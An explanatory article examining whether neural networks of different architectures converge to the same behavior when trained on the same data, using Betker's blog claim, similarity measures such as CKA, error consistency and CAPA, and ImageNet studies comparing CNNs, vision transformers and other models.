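# Do different neural network architectures behave alike when trained on the same data?

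## What is being claimed when people say the dataset is the model?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. Its architecture is its design: which operations it applies to an input and how they connect, before any training. Training sets the weights. A program runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, often millions of times over. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) lists what goes into the procedure, which one can write as a formula:

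trained weights = Train(architecture, data, hyperparameters, seed)

Hyperparameters are settings such as the size of each step. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In terms of this formula, asking whether different architectures behave alike means asking how much the trained network's behavior changes when the architecture changes and the data stay the same.

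A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position of an image. In a transformer, every part of the input can use information directly from every other part; a vision transformer (ViT) does this with image patches. Recurrent networks read a sequence in order and keep information about earlier inputs in a fixed-size memory. State-space models are a newer version of that idea, as the Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* explains, and Mamba is the leading example. The boundary between recurrent and state-space models is loose enough that Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* uses "state space model" and "modern recurrent model" as names for the same class.

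These designs differ in inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A CNN is built to process a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image, while a ViT has to learn most of this from examples. Many practitioners think that, despite this difference, a CNN and a ViT trained on the same photographs end up behaving mostly alike.

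### Betker's post

The best-known statement of that view is James Betker's five-paragraph blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). Betker, who had been training generative models at OpenAI for almost a year, wrote that he was struck by how similar all the training runs were. He claimed that nearly every model with enough weights and training time, given the same dataset, "converges to the same point".

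Betker's two examples come from image generation. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image by removing noise step by step, and Betker reported that large enough convolutional diffusion models produce the same images as ViT generators. Autoregressive models build their output piece by piece, basing each piece on the earlier ones, and he wrote that sampling from them gives the same images as diffusion. He concluded that architecture, hyperparameters and optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) do not determine behavior: "It’s determined by your dataset, nothing else." On this account, the names ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets rather than sets of weights.

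Betker's post gives no measurements, sample images or description of the runs, so nobody can check its claim from the post alone. The impression it records is still some evidence, because Betker had trained an unusual number of models.

He still saw value in architecture. In *Compute Multipliers* (November 2023), he wrote that a discovery that raises efficiency by 20% works as if the training fleet had 20% more GPUs. He argued that anyone who proposes a replacement for the transformer should show that it reaches a lower test loss (average error on held-out data) with the same amount of compute. In *Learned Structures* (2024), he added that only a few kinds of architectural change help at every scale. Some keep training numerically stable, and others, including attention, give a network's internal signals new ways to interact.

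Together, the posts suggest that the dataset determines where a network ends up, and the architecture determines how efficiently it gets there. This is easier to defend than "nothing else", but it leaves architecture a larger role than it seems to, because real training runs stop at a finite budget, and at any finite budget a more efficient architecture will have got further. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (August 2026) allows for this by describing pretrained models as approximations of the data distribution whose fidelity depends on the model's capacity, its numerical behavior and how well the optimizer can work the data into the weights.

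*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that CNNs and transformers reach similar performance on vision tasks once researchers match compute, data size and training recipe, and that different diffusion architectures generate near-identical images from the same noise. Unlike Betker, the paper takes this as a sign that the architectures share similar inductive biases. It also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out any single learning strategy that generalizes on completely arbitrary data, so a learner needs some biases of its own. On this reading, the dataset seems to decide everything because the architectures in common use have similar biases. Both accounts predict that a CNN and a ViT will agree, but only Betker's predicts that an architecture with a markedly different bias will agree too, given enough size and training.

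### Turning the slogan into something testable

"The same point" could mean several things, some much easier to satisfy than others. The post contains at least four separate claims.

- Two large networks with different architectures, trained to the end on one dataset, give the same outputs for the same inputs, or at least differ no more than two runs of a single architecture do.
- A convolutional diffusion model and a ViT diffusion model turn the same starting noise into the same picture. (A weaker version asks only that their pictures, taken as a collection, have the same statistics.)
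- An autoregressive generator and a diffusion model produce the same range of pictures. Only the weaker, statistical version makes sense here, because the two procedures use randomness differently and have no common starting noise.
- Changing the dataset changes behavior, and changing anything else does not. This is the "nothing else" claim. A single reproducible effect of architecture refutes it as worded, so the more useful question is how large each effect is.

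The claim is hard to refute if "enough weights and training time" is left undefined. If two networks trained on the same data behave differently, a defender can always reply that one was too small or stopped training too early. To test the claim, an experimenter has to define "enough" beforehand, for instance as a given test loss, or else show that the difference between architectures shrinks as both networks grow.

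### Equal scores, equal answers, similar insides

If two image classifiers each get 90% of 1,000 test images right, each makes 100 errors. They might both get the same 100 images wrong, or their errors might not overlap at all, in which case they give different answers on 200 images. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 10 images. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence of equal behavior. Checking for equal behavior requires comparing the classifiers item by item, with a measure such as error consistency (κ) that corrects for the overlap expected by chance.

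*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional similarity, which compares models' outputs, from representational similarity, which compares the activations of their intermediate layers, meaning the numbers that the neurons there produce for a given input. Models whose outputs agree may still have quite different representations. When outputs differ, the representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

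The usual measure of internal similarity is centered kernel alignment (CKA). A researcher feeds the same inputs to both networks, records one layer's activations from each as matrices X and Y (one row per input), subtracts the mean of every column, and computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of activations leaves it unchanged, which is desirable because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary.

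Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, used CKA on pairs of small CNNs trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks in each pair had the same architecture and starting weights. One learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. Mutlu called a pair matched when both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

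Sixteen of 20 pairs met the criterion. The networks in each pair still disagreed on about 3.1% of predictions, and one minus their average CKA over two layers was 0.139, where 0 would mean perfect agreement. In a separate run of five pairs, extending training from 10,000 to 50,000 weight updates did not remove the difference. This CKA score was 0.190 at the end, though the average accuracy gap was only 0.18 points.

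The disagreement is large relative to the error rates. At 10,000 updates the two groups of networks averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy, so their error rates add up to about 2.9%. That is the most the two networks in a pair could disagree on average, and they would reach it only if they never misclassified the same image. The measured disagreement was 2.74%. Assuming both figures cover the same test images, the networks had almost the same accuracy but made almost entirely different mistakes, even though they differed only in the order of their earlier training.

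Their internal differences did not mean that either network had lost information about the digits. When Mutlu froze the networks and trained a fresh linear classifier on top of each, with 500 labeled examples per digit, the two histories differed by only 0.09 points. The activation function did seem to matter. When Mutlu replaced ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, with a variant that keeps a slight slope there, the internal difference shrank in all five pairs tested, though five pairs are too few for the standard tests to reach significance. These results come from one compact CNN on an easy dataset, and Mutlu offers them as an existence result, showing that networks with matched accuracy can still differ in their answers and internals. They don't establish how often this happens in large networks.

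The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 open language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, commonsense and common misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from its activations, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

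Greater internal similarity did not mean greater agreement in the answers either. In the middle layers, pairs of models had a CKA of 0.951 on problems they answered differently and 0.906 on problems they answered the same way. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), except in mathematics, where the pattern reversed.

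Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode the input in a shared way but reason from it differently. The first claim is well supported as a description, but the second is weaker because the evidence for it comes from late-layer activations rather than a comparison of worked solutions. The models also have different vocabularies, which may account for some of the divergence near the output. In one control, untrained models with random weights had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so part of the apparent convergence comes from the shared transformer design rather than from learning. The study shows that similar activations are no substitute for comparing outputs, but it cannot test Betker's claim because the 14 models had different training data.

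### Three comparisons

A fair test of the claim varies the architecture, the data and the random seed one at a time. Training different architectures on the same data shows what the architecture contributes, and training one architecture on different datasets shows what the data contribute. Varying only the seed is easy to leave out, but it supplies the baseline, which is how much two networks differ when their architecture and data are the same.

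A hypothetical example shows why all three comparisons are necessary. Suppose a CNN and a ViT trained on the same photographs disagree on 12% of test images. If two CNNs trained on those photographs with different seeds disagree on 11%, changing the architecture adds almost no disagreement, but if they disagree on only 2%, it adds a lot. If a CNN trained on other photographs disagrees with the original CNN on 40%, the data matter more than the architecture in both cases, even though the architecture's effect is far from zero in the second.

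A high correlation between models can look less impressive next to a baseline. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked how attention to the immediately preceding token developed during training in Pythia, a family of open language models. The developmental curves correlated at 0.95 on average between Pythia models of different sizes, and at 0.99 between reruns of one model with different seeds. That gap is only as large as the reported spread among the reruns (a standard deviation of 0.04). The curves also describe the models' internals rather than their behavior, and a difference in size is a mild test compared with a change from a transformer to Mamba.

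Holding "everything else" fixed is hard because a step size that suits a CNN may suit a ViT badly. Researchers have to choose what to equalize when they compare the two. If they equalize compute, as Betker recommends for judging new designs, a less efficient architecture will have learned less and will behave differently partly for that reason. Equalizing test loss largely removes that difference, but it also excludes the cases in which one architecture never reaches the other's loss, which are the most damaging to the claim. It makes sense to report both comparisons.

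The size of each change also matters. If an experimenter swaps a transformer for a slightly modified one, and encyclopedia articles for forum comments, the data will dominate. If the experimenter instead compares a transformer with a network that cannot relate one word to another, using two random halves of a single corpus as the datasets, architecture will appear to be all that matters.

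## How is agreement in errors measured beyond chance?

Two image classifiers that each label 95% of their test images correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never miss the same image. High raw agreement between a CNN and a ViT may therefore show only that both are accurate.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to correct for this. They scored every answer simply as right or wrong, however many labels there were to choose from. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of items on which the two classifiers are both right or both wrong. The expected overlap, c_exp, is what two classifiers with the same accuracies, p1 and p2, would reach if their errors were independent. They would both be right on a share p1·p2 of the items and both wrong on (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so

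c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Error consistency is the observed excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The measure is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for agreement between human raters, applied here to right and wrong answers. It is 0 at chance, 1 when the two classifiers fail on exactly the same items, and negative when their errors overlap less than expected by chance.

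Take two models that each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and overlap on 90% of them:

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 750 |
| Only the first right | 160 | 50 |
| Only the second right | 160 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 150 |

The overlap expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69. If both models were instead right 95% of the time, the expected overlap would be 0.905, and the same 90% overlap would give a κ of about −0.05.

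Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ as a copying rate in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If the second model copies the first one's result, right or wrong, with probability p_copy on each item, and is otherwise right or wrong independently at the same accuracy, then κ equals p_copy. The two models in the example overlap as much as they would if one copied the other on 69% of the questions.

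Real models can reach that level without any copying, because κ compares them only with models whose results are independent. The numerator of κ is twice the covariance between the two sets of results, so κ rises with anything that makes both models right on some items and wrong on others, such as blurring some images so heavily that any classifier would fail on them. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) makes a similar point about comparisons with people, where κ measures whether the items that are hard for people are also hard for the model.

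### When the accuracies differ

κ can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal. Otherwise the better classifier must be right on some items that the other gets wrong, and the overlap cannot exceed 1 − |p1 − p2|. It also cannot fall below |p1 + p2 − 1|. For accuracies of 90% and 60%, the expected overlap is 0.58 and the actual overlap must lie between 0.50 and 0.70, which confines κ to the range from −0.19 to 0.29. The upper limit applies even if every question the weaker model gets right is one the stronger model gets right too.

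κ is 0 when only one classifier is perfect, no matter which errors the other makes. If both are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

Some published values are close to such a ceiling. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and CNNs on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counted the shape as the correct answer. The ten people averaged about 78%, and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 18%. At those accuracies κ cannot exceed about 0.12, so the reported value of 0.07 shows more agreement than it seems to.

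A CNN and a ViT trained on the same photographs may also differ in accuracy, and part of a low κ between them could come from that gap. In the copying model, the gap multiplies p_copy by

f = 2·p1(1 − p1) / (p1 + p2 − 2·p1·p2)

where p1 is the accuracy of the model that supplies the copied answers. The factor is 1 when p1 is 50%, whatever p2 is. For this reason Klein and colleagues recommend that studies comparing several networks with people use images that the people get right about half the time. Without such a reference, it is safest to compare networks of similar accuracy, or at least to report the highest κ that their accuracies allow.

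### Different mistakes and different strategies

Error consistency (κ) counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one classifier that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes them for books. If both fail on the same bears, κ is as high as if both had mistaken them for cats.

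A high κ also doesn't establish that two systems work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which follow different steps but always return the same list. They regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. A low κ counts against a shared strategy only if the accuracies would have allowed a high κ. Whether the strategies match matters less for Betker's claim, which is about outputs, than for claims about how networks process images. It still matters somewhat, because two networks with different strategies may agree on the test images but disagree on other kinds of images.

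Better measures distinguish identical wrong answers from different ones. The simplest is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used this rate to compare language models on multiple-choice questions. With four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones will agree a third of the time. If the number of options k varies between questions, the chance rate is the average of 1/(k − 1). It was 0.127 on one of the paper's two question sets, where most questions had ten options.

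This rate is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure how often both models get the same question wrong. Two models could both fail on only five of 1,000 questions, give matching wrong answers on all five, and have a rate of 100%.

For image classifiers, Xu and colleagues compute Cohen's kappa only on the images that both classifiers get wrong, and call the result misclassification agreement. They estimate chance agreement from how often each classifier uses each label on those images. The measure requires labels that keep the same meaning throughout the test, as "cat" does, so it doesn't suit multiple-choice exams, where option B means something different in each question.

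### CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure for multiple-choice tests called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It keeps the form of κ but changes both terms:

CAPA = (a_obs − a_exp) / (1 − a_exp)

A language model assigns a probability to each answer option. For each question, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products gives the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average of this chance over all questions is a_obs.

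For the chance term, let q1 and q2 be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. Then

a_exp = q1·q2 + (1 − q1)(1 − q2) · (average of 1/(k − 1))

The last factor reflects an assumption that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

Comparing models' probabilities helps because their top choices alone can be misleading. Two models that give the first of two options 49% and 51% make nearly identical predictions, but their top choices differ. Two others that give it 99% and 51% make the same choice with very different confidence.

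Goel and colleagues work through a case with two questions and two options each. The two models assign the correct option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 on the first question, and 0.2 and 0.4 on the second. Both models get the first question right and the second wrong, so κ is 1. CAPA uses the probabilities themselves. Observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the first question and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56 on the second, which average 0.61. Both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the chance term is 0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.505, and CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.21.

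With the same numbers, an exact copy of the first model would score only 0.49 against the original, because CAPA treats the two as drawing their answers separately. A score near 1 therefore requires models that are confident as well as alike. Goel and colleagues want confident agreement to count for more, but anyone using CAPA to test whether two networks have reached "the same point" needs to know what each would score against itself.

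When probabilities are unavailable, one can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. With two options per question, CAPA then equals error consistency. With more options the measures separate, as the earlier example shows if its 1,000 questions had four options each. The models were both wrong on 150 questions, and they might have given the same wrong answer on only a third of these or on all of them:

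| Measure | Same wrong answer on 50 of 150 | Same wrong answer on all 150 |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Same-wrong-answer rate | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| CAPA, from chosen answers | 0.42 | 0.71 |

In the middle column, when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer no more often than chance. CAPA is still well above 0 because the models fail on the same questions far more often than independent models would. Since CAPA combines these two kinds of similarity, it makes sense to report the same-wrong-answer rate beside it.

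### Popular wrong answers

CAPA and the usual baseline for the same-wrong-answer rate both assume that independent models, when they err, are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. Real questions often have one wrong option that is more plausible than the others, and two models that both choose it may have little else in common.

Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its language models were marked wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option, but six of those questions had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option.

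Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate chance agreement instead of assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly. For each pair among 38 models, they set the level expected by chance from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. Their measure is the share of matching wrong answers among cases where at least one of the two models errs, corrected for chance.

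This baseline is better for finding pairs of models that are unusually alike, but less suitable for testing whether the dataset determines behavior. If all 38 models choose the same wrong option because they learned it from the same web pages, the baseline includes the influence of the shared data, so the correction removes it.

### How many test items are enough?

All of these measures depend on which items happen to be in the test. Klein and colleagues estimate the resulting uncertainty in κ by bootstrapping. They draw N items at random, with repeats allowed, from a test of N items, keep the two classifiers' results on each item together, and recalculate κ. They do this many times and take the central 95% of the values as a confidence interval. Before collecting any data, an experimenter can use the copying model to generate artificial results with a chosen κ and see how wide the interval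 will be.

Klein and colleagues applied the method to an earlier comparison of 52 vision models with human observers on distorted images, with 160 to 640 images per condition. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than the models were with people. But when they ranked the models by their κ with people, every model's interval overlapped with its neighbors' intervals. They concluded that many of the reported differences between models are not statistically significant.

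Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious test, because two models that saw the same images can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The ranking was also fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the original order and the resampled ones. The study undermines claims that one model is slightly more humanlike than the next, but not comparisons between models at the top and bottom of the list.

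Klein and colleagues found even less certainty in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain. Any of the top ten models by κ could have been second-best. This result is more tentative because the models' answers to individual images were not available, so they had to simulate them with the copying model.

Suppose the two models from the example had answered 160 questions, the number of items Geirhos and colleagues used in their tests with line drawings and silhouettes. In the same proportions as before, both models would be right on 120 questions, both would be wrong on 24, and only one would be right on 16. κ would still be 0.69, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.83 by the standard large-sample formula. Moving one question from agreement to disagreement would lower κ by about 0.02.

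A test set of 160 images is enough to rule out chance, since two independent classifiers with about 80% accuracy would rarely produce a κ above 0.15 on it. But it is usually too small to measure the effect of architecture. For example, two CNNs with different seeds might have a κ of 0.75, and a CNN and a ViT a κ of 0.65, with all of them about 80% accurate. If the sampling errors in the two values are independent, the margin of error on the difference of 0.10 is about 0.20 with 160 images and 0.08 with 1,000, so 160 images would be too few to show whether architecture mattered.

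κ is harder to estimate when accuracy is very high. A classifier that is 98% accurate makes about three errors on 160 images, and κ then depends on whether those few errors coincide with the other classifier's. Resampling also becomes biased, because in some samples one of the classifiers makes no errors, which gives a κ of 0. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 items, hard enough to keep accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%.

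Test sets are small mostly because they were designed for experiments with people, who get tired. Researchers who compare only networks can easily use tens of thousands of images. Even then, the interval applies only to the particular networks tested. Retraining them with new seeds could change κ by more than one would expect from the interval, so researchers need to train several networks of each architecture to draw conclusions about the architectures themselves.

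## Do image classifiers with different architectures make the same mistakes?

Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Many groups have trained their own architectures on these photographs, so researchers can download trained networks with dozens of different architectures and much the same training data, then compare their errors image by image.

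### Ordinary photographs

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared the mistakes of 66 image classifiers, mainly to study the effects of reusing test data rather than those of architecture. For almost a decade, researchers had picked their best designs by scoring them on the same test images. In theory, this should have produced models that did well on those images and worse on new ones, but there was little sign of it. Mania and colleagues suspected that the models were too similar for the repeated testing to do much harm.

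The collection covered the main CNN families of the time, including AlexNet (the network that made CNNs popular in 2012), VGG, Inception, ResNet and DenseNet. Across its 2,145 pairs of models, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

The models' average accuracy was 75.6%. Two models with that accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 0.756² + 0.244² ≈ 0.63 of the images. The observed overlap was 0.85, so κ is about (0.85 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.6. This is approximate because the models' accuracies varied, and κ computed from averages is not the average κ.

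All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the 50,000 test images and wrong on the same 4.7%, or about 2,350 images. If their errors were independent, we would not expect any images in either group.

Mania and colleagues also ran an automated search for new architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Twenty designs picked at random from the search averaged 96.8% accuracy and overlapped on 97.5% of the images. This overlap is much higher than on ImageNet almost entirely because accuracy is higher, and κ is again about 0.6.

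*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) measured how often the less accurate of two models was right on an image that the more accurate one got wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. A more accurate model therefore classifies correctly most of the images that a less accurate one does, plus some others.

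How surprising this is depends on the models' accuracies. If one model is right on 25% of images and another on 80%, chance alone would make the first right and the second wrong on only 5% of images, so a low figure for such a pair is weak evidence that they make the same mistakes. For two models at the average accuracy of 75.6%, the figure expected by chance is 18%, so 9% corresponds to a κ of about 0.5 and 5% to a κ of about 0.7.

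Mania and Sra ended by asking whether models are similar because of their training data, the type of model or something else. They could not answer this from their comparison, because the models had different architectures but mostly the same training data.

### Drawings, silhouettes and mixed-up textures

Ordinary test photographs resemble the training images, so two networks could agree on them and still behave differently on other kinds of images. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 ImageNet-trained CNNs with ten people on out-of-distribution images, which differ systematically from the training data. They used line drawings, black silhouettes and the cue-conflict images described earlier, which combine one object's shape with another's texture. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as car or chair.

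On all three kinds of image, the CNNs agreed more with one another than the people did. The highest κ was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on the line drawings. These networks have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently, yet one was right and the other wrong on only about a dozen of the 160 drawings. Both networks misclassified most of the drawings, with accuracies of 24% and 20%.

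That value probably overstates how alike the two networks are, because it is the largest of 120 pairwise values from a small test. But the general pattern doesn't depend on this pair. Agreement was high both within and across architecture families. It was higher on average between networks from the same family, such as two ResNets, so architecture had some effect.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network modeled on the primate visual system. It passes signals through some layers repeatedly, whereas ResNet-50 processes an image in a single pass. CORnet-S then led the Brain-Score benchmark, so one might have expected its errors to resemble people's more than ResNet-50's do.

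On the 1,280 cue-conflict images, κ was 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50, compared with an average of 0.331 between two people. Each network's κ with people was only about 0.07, slightly below AlexNet's 0.080. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 each classified 18% of the images correctly, so no accuracy gap limits their κ, and with this many images the margin of error is only about 0.05. The recurrence in CORnet-S made very little difference on these images.

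The evidence that CNNs and people make different mistakes is weaker, because the CNNs were much less accurate. On the line drawings, people averaged about 87% and ResNet-50 scored 14%. At those accuracies κ cannot exceed about 0.05, so near-zero agreement was unavoidable. The comparison is fairer on silhouettes, where the networks did better. On those images, CNNs with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed more with people.

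### Changing the data instead of the architecture

A direct test has to change the training data as well. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) included one in an appendix to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, where they measured κ between a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and each of four other networks.

Three of the four networks were also trained on ImageNet. VGG-16 is a CNN with an older, simpler design, and ViT-S is a small vision transformer. BagNet-9 is a deliberately limited CNN that classifies an image from patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ignores how the patches are arranged. The fourth was another ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet whose photographs have the textures of paintings.

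| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylized images | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ViT-S, same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| BagNet-9, same data | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
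| *Number of images* | 800 | 800 | 160 | 160 | 1,280 | |

On average, a CNN and a transformer trained on the same data agreed much more than two networks with the same architecture trained on different data. This is the best support so far for Betker's view that data matters more than architecture.

BagNet-9 is evidence against the stronger claim that only data matter. It was trained on the same data as ResNet-50, yet their average κ was slightly lower than the κ between the two ResNet-50s trained on different datasets. An architecture that cannot relate distant parts of an image can change behavior about as much as a different dataset does.

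The transformer also agreed less with ResNet-50 than VGG-16 did on all five sets. On silhouettes the difference of 0.03 is well within sampling error, but on the stylized and cue-conflict images the differences of 0.13 and 0.11 are probably too large to be due to chance. Replacing one CNN with another seems to matter less than replacing a CNN with a transformer.

The comparison between datasets may exaggerate the effect of the data, because differences in accuracy limit how high κ can be. The stylized test images come from Stylized-ImageNet, and only one of the two ResNet-50s was trained on such images, which probably creates a large gap in accuracy. Cue-conflict images raise the same problem. In the 2020 study, the share of shape choices among answers that matched either the shape or the texture ranged from about 21% to 81% across CNNs with different amounts of stylized training. The accuracy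 gap is a real effect of the data, but it makes κ a poor measure of whether the remaining errors also differ.

The ceiling on κ may also explain why changing the training data made almost no difference on silhouettes, where κ with the standard ResNet-50 was 0.67 for the second ResNet-50 and 0.71 for VGG-16. The lack of texture in silhouettes can't be the whole reason, since line drawings lack it too and κ between the two ResNet-50s was only 0.10 there. The standard ResNet-50 was right on 54% of the silhouettes but only 14% of the line drawings, so any network much better at line drawings would have had a low κ with it. This explanation is a guess, because Geirhos and colleagues don't report the second ResNet-50's accuracies beside the κ values. If it is right, silhouettes are the fairest of the five tests, and they show the smallest effect of the data.

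The other exception is BagNet-9 on cue-conflict images. Its κ of 0.44 is nearly as high as the transformer's 0.48, although BagNet-9's κ was far lower on the other sets except line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues had predicted that the transformer would agree with ResNet-50 much more than BagNet-9 would, because flexible networks can all exploit the same shortcuts in the training data. They suggest that BagNet-9 may still be flexible enough to learn a similar rule for these images, which seems plausible because small patches contain a lot of texture. They also acknowledge that their hypothesis may be wrong.

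Each number in the table comes from one pair of trained networks, and no row compares two ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s that differ only in their random seed. So it is unclear whether VGG-16's average κ of 0.66 is as high as κ can be expected to get or well below that. Betker's claim that architectures converge to "the same point" depends on which is true.

### Networks that leave the cluster

The main part of the 2021 paper compared 52 models with one another and with people. Besides ordinary CNNs and vision transformers, they included self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, and adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images altered to cause errors. On sketches, most of these models made very similar errors, regardless of architecture or training method.

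Some models trained on far more data made mistakes that partly differed from those of standard networks. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned from 400 million captioned images, and the two SWSL models learned from 940 million images. Their errors on sketches were closer to people's, and the study found the first models that agreed more with people than with standard networks. Mania and Sra had already guessed that CLIP would differ from earlier models, because its accuracy held up unusually well on a newly collected ImageNet test set.

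SWSL is clearer evidence than CLIP for an effect of data. One of the two SWSL models is a ResNet-50, the same architecture as a model in the cluster, though it differed in training method as well as data. CLIP combines a new dataset, a new training objective and a transformer, so any of them could explain its behavior.

Geirhos and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images relabeled with CLIP's predictions, but its accuracy on altered images did not improve, so better labels probably don't explain CLIP's results. A CLIP model built on ResNet-50 instead of a transformer also did poorly on most of the altered images. The team concluded that CLIP's results depend on the combination of architecture and training objective. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the dataset alone determines behavior, though the two CLIP models may also have differed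 in capacity.

More data did not reliably make errors more humanlike either. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, had the highest average accuracy across the 17 test sets, at 83%, but its average κ with people was 0.169, lower than the 0.208 of an ordinary ResNet-50. The SWSL version of ResNet-50 had almost the same κ as the ordinary one, 0.211, even though it made different errors on sketches. CLIP had the highest κ, 0.281.

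On five of the 17 sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were more accurate than the models, and κ with people rose almost in step with a model's accuracy. Part of this rise is arithmetic, because the maximum possible κ increases as a network's accuracy approaches that of people. On the other 12 sets, more accurate models were no more consistent with people.

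In a regression across the 52 models, a larger training set and a transformer architecture both predicted a higher κ with people. The evidence was much stronger for training set size (p ≈ 0.00003) than for architecture (p ≈ 0.02). These results don't measure how much the models agreed with one another.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Models trained on web data may also have an unfair advantage on older tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web collections contain blurred and noisy images and many artistic styles. CLIP and SWSL may therefore have fallen outside the cluster on sketches partly because they had seen many sketches in training. If so, the training data still explain the difference, but through familiarity with sketches rather than a new way of recognizing objects.

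Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One replaces small tiles of an image with other pictures of similar color, and another breaks the image into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models, including vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer CNN. The best models matched or outperformed the best people.

They also examined nine models pretrained on the same web collection, LAION-2B. The standard deviation of the models' accuracies was about 27 percentage points on the new distortions, compared with an average of about 10 on other out-of-distribution tests. Some of that spread may come from pooling mild and severe distortions, and the models may differ in size as well as design. Still, the result suggests that models with the same pretraining data can differ considerably on images very unlike any in that data.

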